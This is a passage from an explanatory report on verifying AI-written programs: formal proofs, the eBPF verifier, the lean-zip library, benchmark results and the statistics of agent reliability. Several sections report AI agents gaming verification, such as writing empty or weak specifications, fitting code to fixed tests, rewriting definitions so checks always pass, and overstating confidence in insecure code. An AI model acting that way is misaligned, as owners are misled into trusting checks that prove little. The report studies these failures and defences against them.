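Such a proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Many tools use a contract for each function. The precondition, P, describes the inputs the function must handle, and the postcondition, Q, describes what must be true of its result. Verifying the code C against the contract means proving:

{P} C {Q}

In words, whenever an input satisfies P and C finishes, the result satisfies Q. Many tools also demand a proof that C finishes.

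*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The example is a function that adds the whole numbers from 0 to *n*. Its precondition is *n* ≥ 0, and its postcondition is that the result *s* equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The code starts with *i* = 0 and *s* = 0, then repeatedly raises *i* by 1 and adds the new *i* to *s* until *i* reaches *n*.

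No tool could run this loop for every *n*. Instead, the programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that is true before and after each pass:

s = i(i + 1)/2, with 0 ≤ i ≤ n

The invariant is true at the start, when *i* and *s* are both 0. If it is true for some *i*, the next pass adds *i* + 1 to *s*, and *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, so it is also true for *i* + 1. The loop ends when *i* = *n*, at which point the invariant is the postcondition. A solver confirms each step, and the result then holds for every *n*.

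In Dafny, the solver does most of the proving and the programmer adds hints such as invariants. Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, requires a complete proof, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. This checking is mechanical even when finding the proof takes great skill, so an owner can accept a proof from an unreliable AI model, provided that the checker is sound.

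The conclusion also depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything the proof relies on without verifying. This includes the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime (code that manages memory and files for the program), the operating system and the hardware. An error in any of them can make a verified program misbehave. The specification needs just as much care, because the checker cannot determine whether it describes what the owner wanted.

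### Proving that the importer stays in its directory

Let D be the import directory, and let W(*a*) be the set of paths that the importer writes to while it unpacks an archive *a*. The owner might ask for a proof of this property:

for every archive a and every path p in W(a), resolve(p) lies inside D

Here resolve(*p*) is the file's actual location after the operating system has followed every "go up one level" step and every symbolic link.

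For ordinary file names, a fairly short proof would show that the code works out each name's final location and writes only if that location is inside D. Symbolic links make the proof harder because the final location depends on which links are on the disk at the time, including any the archive has created. The proof therefore needs a mathematical model of the file system. If that model assumes that no other program changes the directory, the proof can be valid while the real importer remains vulnerable to a program that swaps a folder for a link between the check and the write.

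The property restricts only where the importer writes. An importer could satisfy it and still write nothing, give a customer's file to the wrong owner, fill the disk from a tiny archive, or read the machine's password file and send it to a stranger. The owner could state further properties to exclude these behaviors, but would have to think of them first. A proof covers every input for each property the owner states, but Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about negative requirements still applies to the list of properties.

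Still, this single property excludes the importer's worst known flaw, and no number of hostile test archives could establish as much.

### The check that guards the Linux kernel

Linux already decides automatically whether to let some code run with kernel access. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. The eBPF verifier checks each program before it is loaded and rejects any that fail.

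The kernel's developers wrote the rules, which apply to every program of a given type. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a program must finish within a reasonable time, must not read arbitrary or uninitialized memory, and must release any lock it holds. Whoever writes the program, human or AI, cannot weaken these rules to get it accepted.

*eBPF verifier*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a two-step check. The verifier first maps the program's possible jumps and rejects the program if any code is unreachable. It then simulates the paths from the first instruction, recording what every register (a small storage slot in the processor) might contain, such as a pointer to a known block of memory or a number within some range. When the program branches, the verifier splits the range. For example, if a register holds a number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds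 20, the verifier continues with 21 to 30 on one path and 10 to 20 on the other. It allows a memory access only if every value in the range is safe. To save time, it skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case at the same point.

These checks limit what people can write. Until Linux 5.3, the eBPF verifier rejected every loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end, but it counts the instructions in each pass separately and rejects the program if the total exceeds one million.

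It also rejects some programs that are safe. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte block. The first takes up *u* bytes, and the program allows the second at most the remaining 800 − *u*. The second record therefore ends at byte 800 at the latest:

u + (800 − u) = 800

The verifier tracks the range of each quantity but not the relationship between them. Based on those ranges alone, the second record could start anywhere from byte 0 to byte 800 and be up to 800 bytes long. It might therefore reach byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

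The developer then has to rewrite the program in a form the verifier accepts, and an AI model can help. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a model repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs in one attempt, and 38 when a tool showed it where the verifier had lost information it needed. The verifier checks each repaired program again, so whoever loads it does not have to trust the model to have followed the kernel's rules.

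Some flaws in the verifier have made it accept unsafe programs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities, collected from kernel repairs, automated bug reports and public records. Of these, 520 were in the verifier and 222 in the compiler that translates accepted programs into machine code. Another 1,851 were in the runtime, the part of the kernel that programs use while they run, and the rest were in tools outside the kernel. Most entries come from repairs that developers made without a public vulnerability record, so the total is not a count of known attacks. The figures suggest, however, that even a perfect verifier would leave about four-fifths of the recorded problems.

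A program can also satisfy every rule and still do harm. For example, a network filter can discard all of a company's payroll traffic without breaking any rule about memory or locks. Tracing programs, which record the machine's activity, are allowed to read kernel memory through special functions because only root can load them. If an administrator loads an AI-written tracing program, the verifier does not check whether it records only what the administrator wanted.

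### Programs that arrive with a proof

The eBPF verifier has to work out for itself why a program is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) had proposed giving that job to the program's supplier. In this scheme, called proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before the first run, so it does not have to trust the supplier. Necula and Lee wrote several network filters this way. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed with no further checks.

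Two recent projects have brought a limited form of the idea to eBPF. Suppose the verifier knows that the facts P hold on some path but cannot establish a safety condition C. It then writes down the dangerous case:

P ∧ ¬C

This formula means that the program takes the path and the condition fails. A solver outside the kernel proves this is impossible, and a checker inside the kernel examines the proof. For the program with the 800-byte block, the proof has 33 steps, and the central ones cancel *u* against −*u*. Cai and colleagues report that such proofs have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

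A faulty checker can accept a false proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one project's checker, which has about five thousand lines of C. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and it accepted some steps without examining them. The researchers showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past the kernel's safety check.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with its own proof, written in Lean. The Lean proof shows that Keel accepts a proof only if the dangerous case is impossible, that Keel makes no memory errors, and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the input size. In tests, Keel rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Its trusted computing base is smaller, but its guarantee still assumes that the eBPF verifier writes down the right dangerous case, that the researchers' model of the kernel's functions is accurate, and that the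 C compiler works.

### How well AI writes verified code

Success rates depend heavily on how much of the work is already done. Breen and colleagues built AxDafny, an agent that proposes Dafny code, reads the verifier's error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. It completed 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, which come with a specification and lack only the proof hints. It did less well on LCB-Pro-Dafny, where it also had to write the program. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, using the Verus verifier.

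| Benchmark | What the AI received | What it had to write | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Specification and program | Proof hints | 92.7% |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Description and specification | Program and proof | 56.4% |
| VeriContest | Description | Program only | 97.5% |
| VeriContest | Description | Specification only | 57.2% |
| VeriContest | Specification and program | Proof only | 13.8% |
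| VeriContest | Description | All three | 6.8% |

The best model on VeriContest, GPT-5.5, could nearly always write a working program but could rarely prove that it worked. The gap between 92.7% on DafnyBench and 13.8% on a similar task in VeriContest exists partly because contest problems tend to need long proofs, and partly because the VeriContest models had a single attempt with no feedback. When Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 revise its proofs on a sample of 200 problems, its success rate rose from 14.5% after one round to 48.5% after ten.

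Both studies date from the first half of 2026, and the developers have since released stronger models, so current agents probably have higher rates. A low rate also matters less here than for ordinary code, because the verifier gives the owner an error message when an agent fails to prove a property, whereas a coding agent that writes an insecure importer may report success.

A verified program can still be unusable because it takes too much time or memory. Breen and colleagues translated their verified LCB-Pro-Dafny solutions into Python and ran the contest's original tests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 were too slow and four used too much memory. Of 52 solutions to medium problems, six passed. None of the 127 solutions gave a wrong answer. The specifications covered the answers but set no limits on time or memory. The translation to Python also explains part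 of the slowness.

### lean-zip: a verified library under attack

The best test so far of what a proof is worth in practice involves software that an archive importer might well use. At the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, the engineer Kim Morrison had AI agents rewrite zlib, a compression library found in countless systems. The result is called lean-zip. Leonardo de Moura, the organisation's chief architect, describes the work in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. The AI was Claude, with no special training in proofs and little human guidance. It wrote a readable version in Lean, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main one is:

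decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

Compressing any data *d* smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level ℓ, and then decompressing it returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break the library. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave another Claude agent the remaining code, fuzzers, and tools that detect memory errors. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known flaws in zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code in 105,823,818 fuzzing runs.

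It did find a flaw in the Lean runtime. When a program requests an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, using 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, sizes wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by falsely listing a file of that size. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because all such proofs assume that the runtime is correct.

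The other flaw was in lean-zip's own archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader takes each file's size from the archive's header and requests that much memory without comparing the figure with the actual size of the archive. The standard unzip program checks the sizes first. Another 156-byte file, whose header gave a size of several exabytes, crashed the program. An attacker could use this flaw to make a service unavailable to its users, which is called denial of service.

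The main theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, whereas an attacker would supply something else. A pair of functions that copied the data unchanged would satisfy the theorem too, although other theorems and the tests rule that out. The clean result on hostile files is probably largely due to the Lean language, which is designed to prevent most memory errors in any program. Still, over a hundred million runs without a memory error in the application code is an impressive result for a program that AI wrote.

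If the company built its importer on lean-zip, decompression would be its least worrying part. Lean-zip's proofs do not cover path traversal, which would happen in the archive reader when it extracts files.

### Proofs that establish little

An AI model that writes its own specification can pass verification by requiring very little of the code. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the function has no postcondition, the Dafny verifier accepts it without proving anything about the result. If the postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, Dafny accepts a function that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

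They then repeated a published method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of short problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition at all. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. The example in the method's instructions has no postcondition either, so the model may have copied it. The 1.9% may also undercount the meaningful postconditions, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to anything else. But for the 94.7%, verification showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

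Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications and faults in the translation or the tests.

Contracts with no content seem to be rare when a model has to write one. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written programs that Verus had accepted and found that only 104 had a contract that excluded every input or allowed every output. Incomplete contracts were far more common. One function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

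To find such gaps, Wang and colleagues compared each generated contract with a reference contract. If P and Q are the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are the reference ones, the generated contract is at least as strong when:

P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀

The function must accept every input that the reference requires it to accept and guarantee at least as much about the result as the reference does. The missing requirement in the example breaks the second condition. The researchers also checked the reverse conditions and tested each contract on concrete inputs and outputs. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed every check. This probably understates the share of good contracts, since many of the others failed only because Verus could not prove a condition. But 23.6% of the accepted programs failed on a concrete case, which is much firmer evidence of a bad contract. The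 models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were well behind the current ones.

Experts make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious contracts from a set of 762 reference contracts and judged that 36 of the 61 probably had defects. Xie and colleagues tested their own benchmark by giving its postconditions wrong answers, and found that 60 of them accepted at least one. One search function was supposed to return two positions in a list, or −1 if the number was absent, but its postcondition accepted −9 and −8.

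The importer's owner could test a specification in the same way, by checking whether it rejects an importer known to have the flaw. The owner should also keep the specification where the coding agent cannot change it. AxDafny compares the contract before and after the agent's work, rejects commands that make the verifier assume a fact without proof, and has a second model look for definitions the agent has rewritten to be always true.

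### The case for verifying much more

For decades, cost was the main obstacle to proving programs correct. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expects AI to make proofs cheap enough for verification to become normal practice. He would then prefer verified AI code to handwritten code. An AI model's tendency to make things up does little harm in writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

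De Moura goes further, arguing that people can no longer review software as fast as AI writes it, so proof has to take over. An agent can fit its code to a fixed set of tests, as the fake compiler in SpecBench showed, but a proof covers every input. De Moura adds that a specification written independently of the AI defends against deliberately planted flaws. Unlike testing, a proof that the importer never writes outside its directory would also cover the live server, as long as the proof's assumptions held there. It would not rule out other planted behaviour, such as copying documents to an outsider.

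The Lean FRO (2026) is working with Signal, the maker of the messaging app, and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, used AI agents to write specifications and proofs for three existing codebases with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the method's value than the number of theorems, since a theorem can be true but unimportant.

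Kleppmann and de Moura both accept that the hard part will now be the specification. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests writing a simple, slow program that is obviously correct and proving that the fast one does the same thing. This suits compression, where the right output is easy to state. It is riskier for security, because the simple and fast versions of an importer could both lack the same check, and the proof would still succeed.

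Kleppmann calls it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a proof checker, because the checker is small and itself verified. The 13 bugs in the eBPF project's checker show that this is not true of every checker. De Moura sets stricter requirements, saying that the checker should be small enough to read in full, that other people should write independent versions for comparison, and that it should not come from the company that supplies the AI. As Lean's chief architect, de Moura has an interest in the matter, but these are sensible conditions for any proof that an owner relies on before granting root access.

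Proof is less useful for the commands that an agent writes and runs during a task, because nobody writes a specification for each one. The eBPF verifier avoids this problem by applying the same rules to every program. But those rules protect the kernel's memory and keep programs from running forever, and a command that deletes the wrong database would not break any of them.

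## Does the AI's success rate on past tasks vouch for its next program?

A company that has AI write dozens of programs a month will rarely have a formal proof for any of them, but it will have some record of how the earlier ones turned out. Suppose the agent that wrote the document importer got 495 of its 500 tasks for the company right. Given that 99% success rate, a busy manager may see no reason to delay the agent's next program.

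The AI's success rate comes entirely from programs other than the importer, some of which the company may have run only once. But the importer has no run history before its first deployment, so until then the success rate is all the manager has.

The three reasons for relying on the AI's past success rate are less certain than they look: the same AI wrote the earlier programs, the new task resembles the old ones, and the average is high. The record itself is also less reliable than it looks. If all three reasons are true, 99% is a fair starting estimate for the new program.

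### What counts as a success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to judge from the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions whether users achieved what they set out to do. A session counted as a verified success if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the code afterwards.

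By this standard, a session that produced the importer with its path traversal flaw could count as a verified success as soon as its tests passed. The company's 495 successes probably also mean only that each program worked when somebody tried it. LSCBench showed that most working programs can still be insecure.

### The same author

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a better process can lead to better programs, but that the link is too weak to be evidence that a particular program is dependable. This is partly because developers rarely make the same thing twice. A factory, by contrast, can test a sample of its bolts and draw conclusions about the rest, because the same process makes the same bolt every time.

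The council was writing about human developers. With an AI model, researchers can do something closer to factory sampling by giving it the same task many times and seeing how much the results vary. But the company's record isn't that kind of sample, because it covers 500 different tasks and the agent may have run on several models over that time.

The success rate also depends on who gives the instructions. In Anthropic's data, users whom the AI judge rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those it rated intermediate or better. The sessions compared involved similar kinds of work and had similar estimated value. The same judge rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may have exaggerated the gap. Still, an experienced engineer's success rate with an agent may not hold for a new colleague.

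### Similar tasks

The importer runs as root and reads files from strangers. If the agent's earlier tasks were mostly internal reports and web forms, probably nobody attacked that code, and the 99% success rate is almost no evidence of how the agent's code handles hostile input.

Even on very similar tasks, a model with a high success rate may not succeed consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differed only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged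 86% on this stricter measure.

Small differences between models on a single try became large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group of four nearly identical questions, it usually did so on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Success on three of the questions was therefore weak evidence that a model would get the fourth right. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, so a second model with an equally good record might well fail on the same question as the first.

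The percentages themselves don't carry over to programming. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and more than half involved images. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. None of the questions required a working program, and the test did not let models run code and correct their mistakes, as a coding agent can.

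### How a high average adds up

If each task succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance that *n* tasks all succeed is:

pⁿ

The expected number of failures is *n*(1 − *p*).

| Success rate per task | Chance that 100 tasks all succeed | Expected failures in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 100 |
| 99% | 37% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.1 |

If an agent succeeds on 99% of tasks, a company using it has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without a failure, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000. To have a 95% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, the company would need an agent that fails about once in 1,950 tasks.

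An agent's actions add up quickly. In Anthropic's data, a typical Claude Code session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. At that rate, 25 sessions involve about 1,000 actions. If each action had a 1% chance of going wrong, the agent would make about ten mistakes, though it would probably notice and correct many of them.

The expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether failures are independent, but the 37% figure does. If an agent always fails at one rare kind of task and succeeds at everything else, many batches of 100 tasks will contain no failures and a few will contain several.

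The results for Gemini 4 Carbon show some of this clustering. It answered 95.6% of questions correctly on a single try. If all 16 answers in a group had been independent, it would have got them all right about 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶), but it did so 80.5% of the time. The model tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. But failures were close to independent across the four versions of a question. The model had a 93.8% chance of answering one question correctly four times, so if the versions were independent, it would get all four versions right every time in about 77% of groups (0.938⁴), not far below the measured 80.5%.

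When failures cluster, a clean record is more likely, but the weakness that causes them remains. If the agent doesn't consider where an archive's files will be extracted, asking it to write the importer again will probably produce the same flaw.

### Failures of very different size

A success rate counts every failure equally, whether the agent formatted a date wrongly or deleted the customer database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One agent's failures are misnamed folders and misplaced files, which take seconds to correct. The other permanently deletes shared documents twice and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

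The two success rates alone would give an owner no reason to prefer either agent. But if the agent has root privileges, the wrong choice could leave the company without a working server.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University defined twelve measures to capture what a success rate leaves out. The measures cover four dimensions borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

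| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
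| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

If an agent succeeds in a share *q* of its attempts at one task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

(2q − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five times. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Consistent failure scores well because an owner can learn which tasks not to give the agent.

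The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the requests, altered data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. They also had the agents rate their own confidence after each task, and used GPT-4o to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

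Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of it because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most breaches were minor or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

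The safety score has a similar weakness, because it multiplies the chance of a breach by its average severity, and a severe breach has only four times the weight of a minor one. An agent that commits minor breaches in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99:

1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

An agent that commits severe breaches in 1% of tasks also scores 0.99. The researchers report frequency and severity separately as well, and the owner of a privileged program should look at those figures first.

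Neither of the study's benchmarks involves writing programs, and the researchers did not test deliberate attacks or products such as Claude Code or Codex. Newer models may also have closed some of the gap. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, so consistency can improve quickly, at least on short questions.

Two equally accurate agents that sometimes fail can differ in a way that matters to an owner, because one may fail on a known set of tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. Some people object that separate measures of reliability are unnecessary because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but accuracy alone doesn't show how consistent a model is if it sometimes fails.

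### Does the AI know which programs are insecure?

A 99% success rate would be far more useful if the model could identify which 1% of its programs fail. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, published in June 2026, tested whether a model's confidence predicts the security of its code. Three models wrote 36,000 Python samples for 100 security-sensitive tasks. In a separate request, each model then estimated the probability that its code was secure. The researchers ran functional tests and attacks on every sample and counted a sample as secure only if it worked and resisted the attack.

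All three models were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini's code was secure 12% to 15% of the time, depending on the randomness setting, but its average stated confidence was about 46 percentage points higher. The most worrying cases were insecure samples that the model had rated at least 80% likely to be secure. These made up 9% to 38% of all samples, depending on the model and which of the study's two sets of results is used. Among only the samples rated that highly, the insecure share was higher.

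The models did much worse on 125 tasks that involved repairing known vulnerabilities in real projects. Between 70% and 83% of their attempts were both confident and insecure. But many of these attempts didn't build, and *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* counts build failures as insecure. Depending on the model, build failures account for 45% to 82% of the extra error in the confidence estimates.

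First discarding code that failed its functional tests made the estimates 31% to 39% more accurate, but it rejected roughly half to six-sevenths of the samples. The researchers conclude that confidence can help people choose what to review first, but that people shouldn't use it to decide what to deploy.

Two of the three models in the study were already old and small when it appeared. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate better than earlier models' did. On GAIA, though, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that gives every program a 90% chance of being correct may be right on average, but it would give a vulnerable importer the same 90% as a safe one.

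### Why experienced users approve more

People also form their own estimate of an agent's success rate by working with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

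Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. There is some evidence that the growing trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The same figures could also reflect habit. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. An interruption also doesn't show that the user caught a dangerous action, since people also interrupt to change their minds or add a detail. The users who stay long enough to become experienced may be those who trusted the agent from the start. In August, Anthropic itself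 gave habit as a reason to replace manual approval, and its experiment with dangerous commands showed that people's attention declines within a single session.

Data on how Anthropic's customers use its models in their own products is also hard to explain by learning alone. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If users had learned where checking matters most, we might expect more checking on the harder work, although complex work is not always risky and approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

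Users probably do learn from experience, but mostly about ordinary failures, which happen often enough for a regular user to develop a good sense of them. Disasters are too rare for that. If one happens in every 10,000 sessions, a user who has completed 750 sessions has a 93% chance of never having seen one. That user's confidence may accurately reflect their experience and still be no guide to whether the agent should have root access.

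### Where a success rate is enough

Success rates are useful for choosing between agents if they measure what the owner cares about. In LSCBench, Kimi-K3 had the highest share of programs that worked but the lowest share that were both working and secure. An owner who ranked the six agents by whether their code worked would have picked the worst one for a privileged importer.

A rate can also help in deciding how much checking a program needs. If *p* is the success rate, *d* the share of failures that a check catches, *L* the loss from a failure and *c* the cost of the check, then checking is worthwhile when:

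(1 − p) · d · L > c

Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of tasks and a review catches half of its failures. If a failure takes an hour to fix, the review saves 18 seconds on average and is hardly worth doing. If a failure means rebuilding a compromised server and everything on it, which takes 2,000 working hours, the review saves ten hours on average, so it would be worth spending a full day on it. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the failure rate, which for a privileged program has to include security failures.

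Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

The success rate may be all the evidence an owner needs for low-stakes work that is easy to undo. Much of what agents do seems to be of this kind. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, although it warned that such averages can hide risky uses. If an agent writes a script to rename scanned documents in a spare copy of a folder, for example, the owner can run it, check the names and delete the copy if they are wrong.

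## How much does a clean run history prove about a program?

Suppose the company deploys the document importer, which unpacks 3,000 archives in its first year without a recorded failure. This run history has one clear advantage over the coding agent's success rate, because every run is of the importer itself. Engineers who work on nuclear and aviation software have studied for decades how much such a record proves. They can quantify it, but the result is less impressive than most people expect and holds only under conditions that many records don't meet.

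### From clean runs to an upper limit

Suppose the importer fails on any given run with probability *p*, and no run affects the next. The chance that *n* runs in a row all succeed is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to tolerate luck of 1 in 20. The 95% upper limit is therefore the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

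(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%, or about one failure in 100 runs. After 3,000, it is 0.1%. The importer's clean year therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in every thousand archives, which would mean three failures a year at the company's rate of use. If one of the 3,000 runs had failed, the limit would have been about 0.16%.

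The 95% means that a program worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a record, as Salako and Zhao explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). It does not mean that this importer has a 95% chance of being better than the limit. To calculate that chance, the owner also needs an estimate of the importer's reliability from before the runs began.

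### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft flight control software can be required to fail no more than once per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether any kind of testing could get around this. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they noted that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

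Another, more hopeful approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years.

A program that runs rarely in service can still build up a long record quickly if each test run is short. If the importer unpacks an archive in a tenth of a second, its owner could test it on 30,000 archives in under an hour, and a clean result would lower the limit to one failure in 10,000. But the test archives have to resemble the ones the importer will receive, and something has to check every result. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

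Part of the difficulty is that many faults appear extremely rarely. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A program with ten such faults would have a 99.8% chance of running for a year without any of them appearing.

Engineers have produced clean records of moderate length for important systems. One example, from Littlewood, is the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its assessors needed about 46,000 clean demands to claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and they ran a test of that size. Without such a test, the experts had agreed that the evidence supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. The experts had plenty of earlier test results, but those tests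 did not represent the demands the system would meet in use.

### How long a clean record is likely to last

An owner may care less about the failure rate than about whether the program will run through next year without failing. Littlewood, citing a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini, reports that a program that has run for a time *t₀* without failing has only an even chance of lasting another *t₀*.

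To see where this comes from, suppose the program fails at a constant rate λ, and that before the record began every value of λ seemed equally plausible. The chance of surviving for a time *t₀* is e^(−λt₀). Averaging over all values of λ, the chance that a program with a clean record of length *t₀* survives for a further time *t* is:

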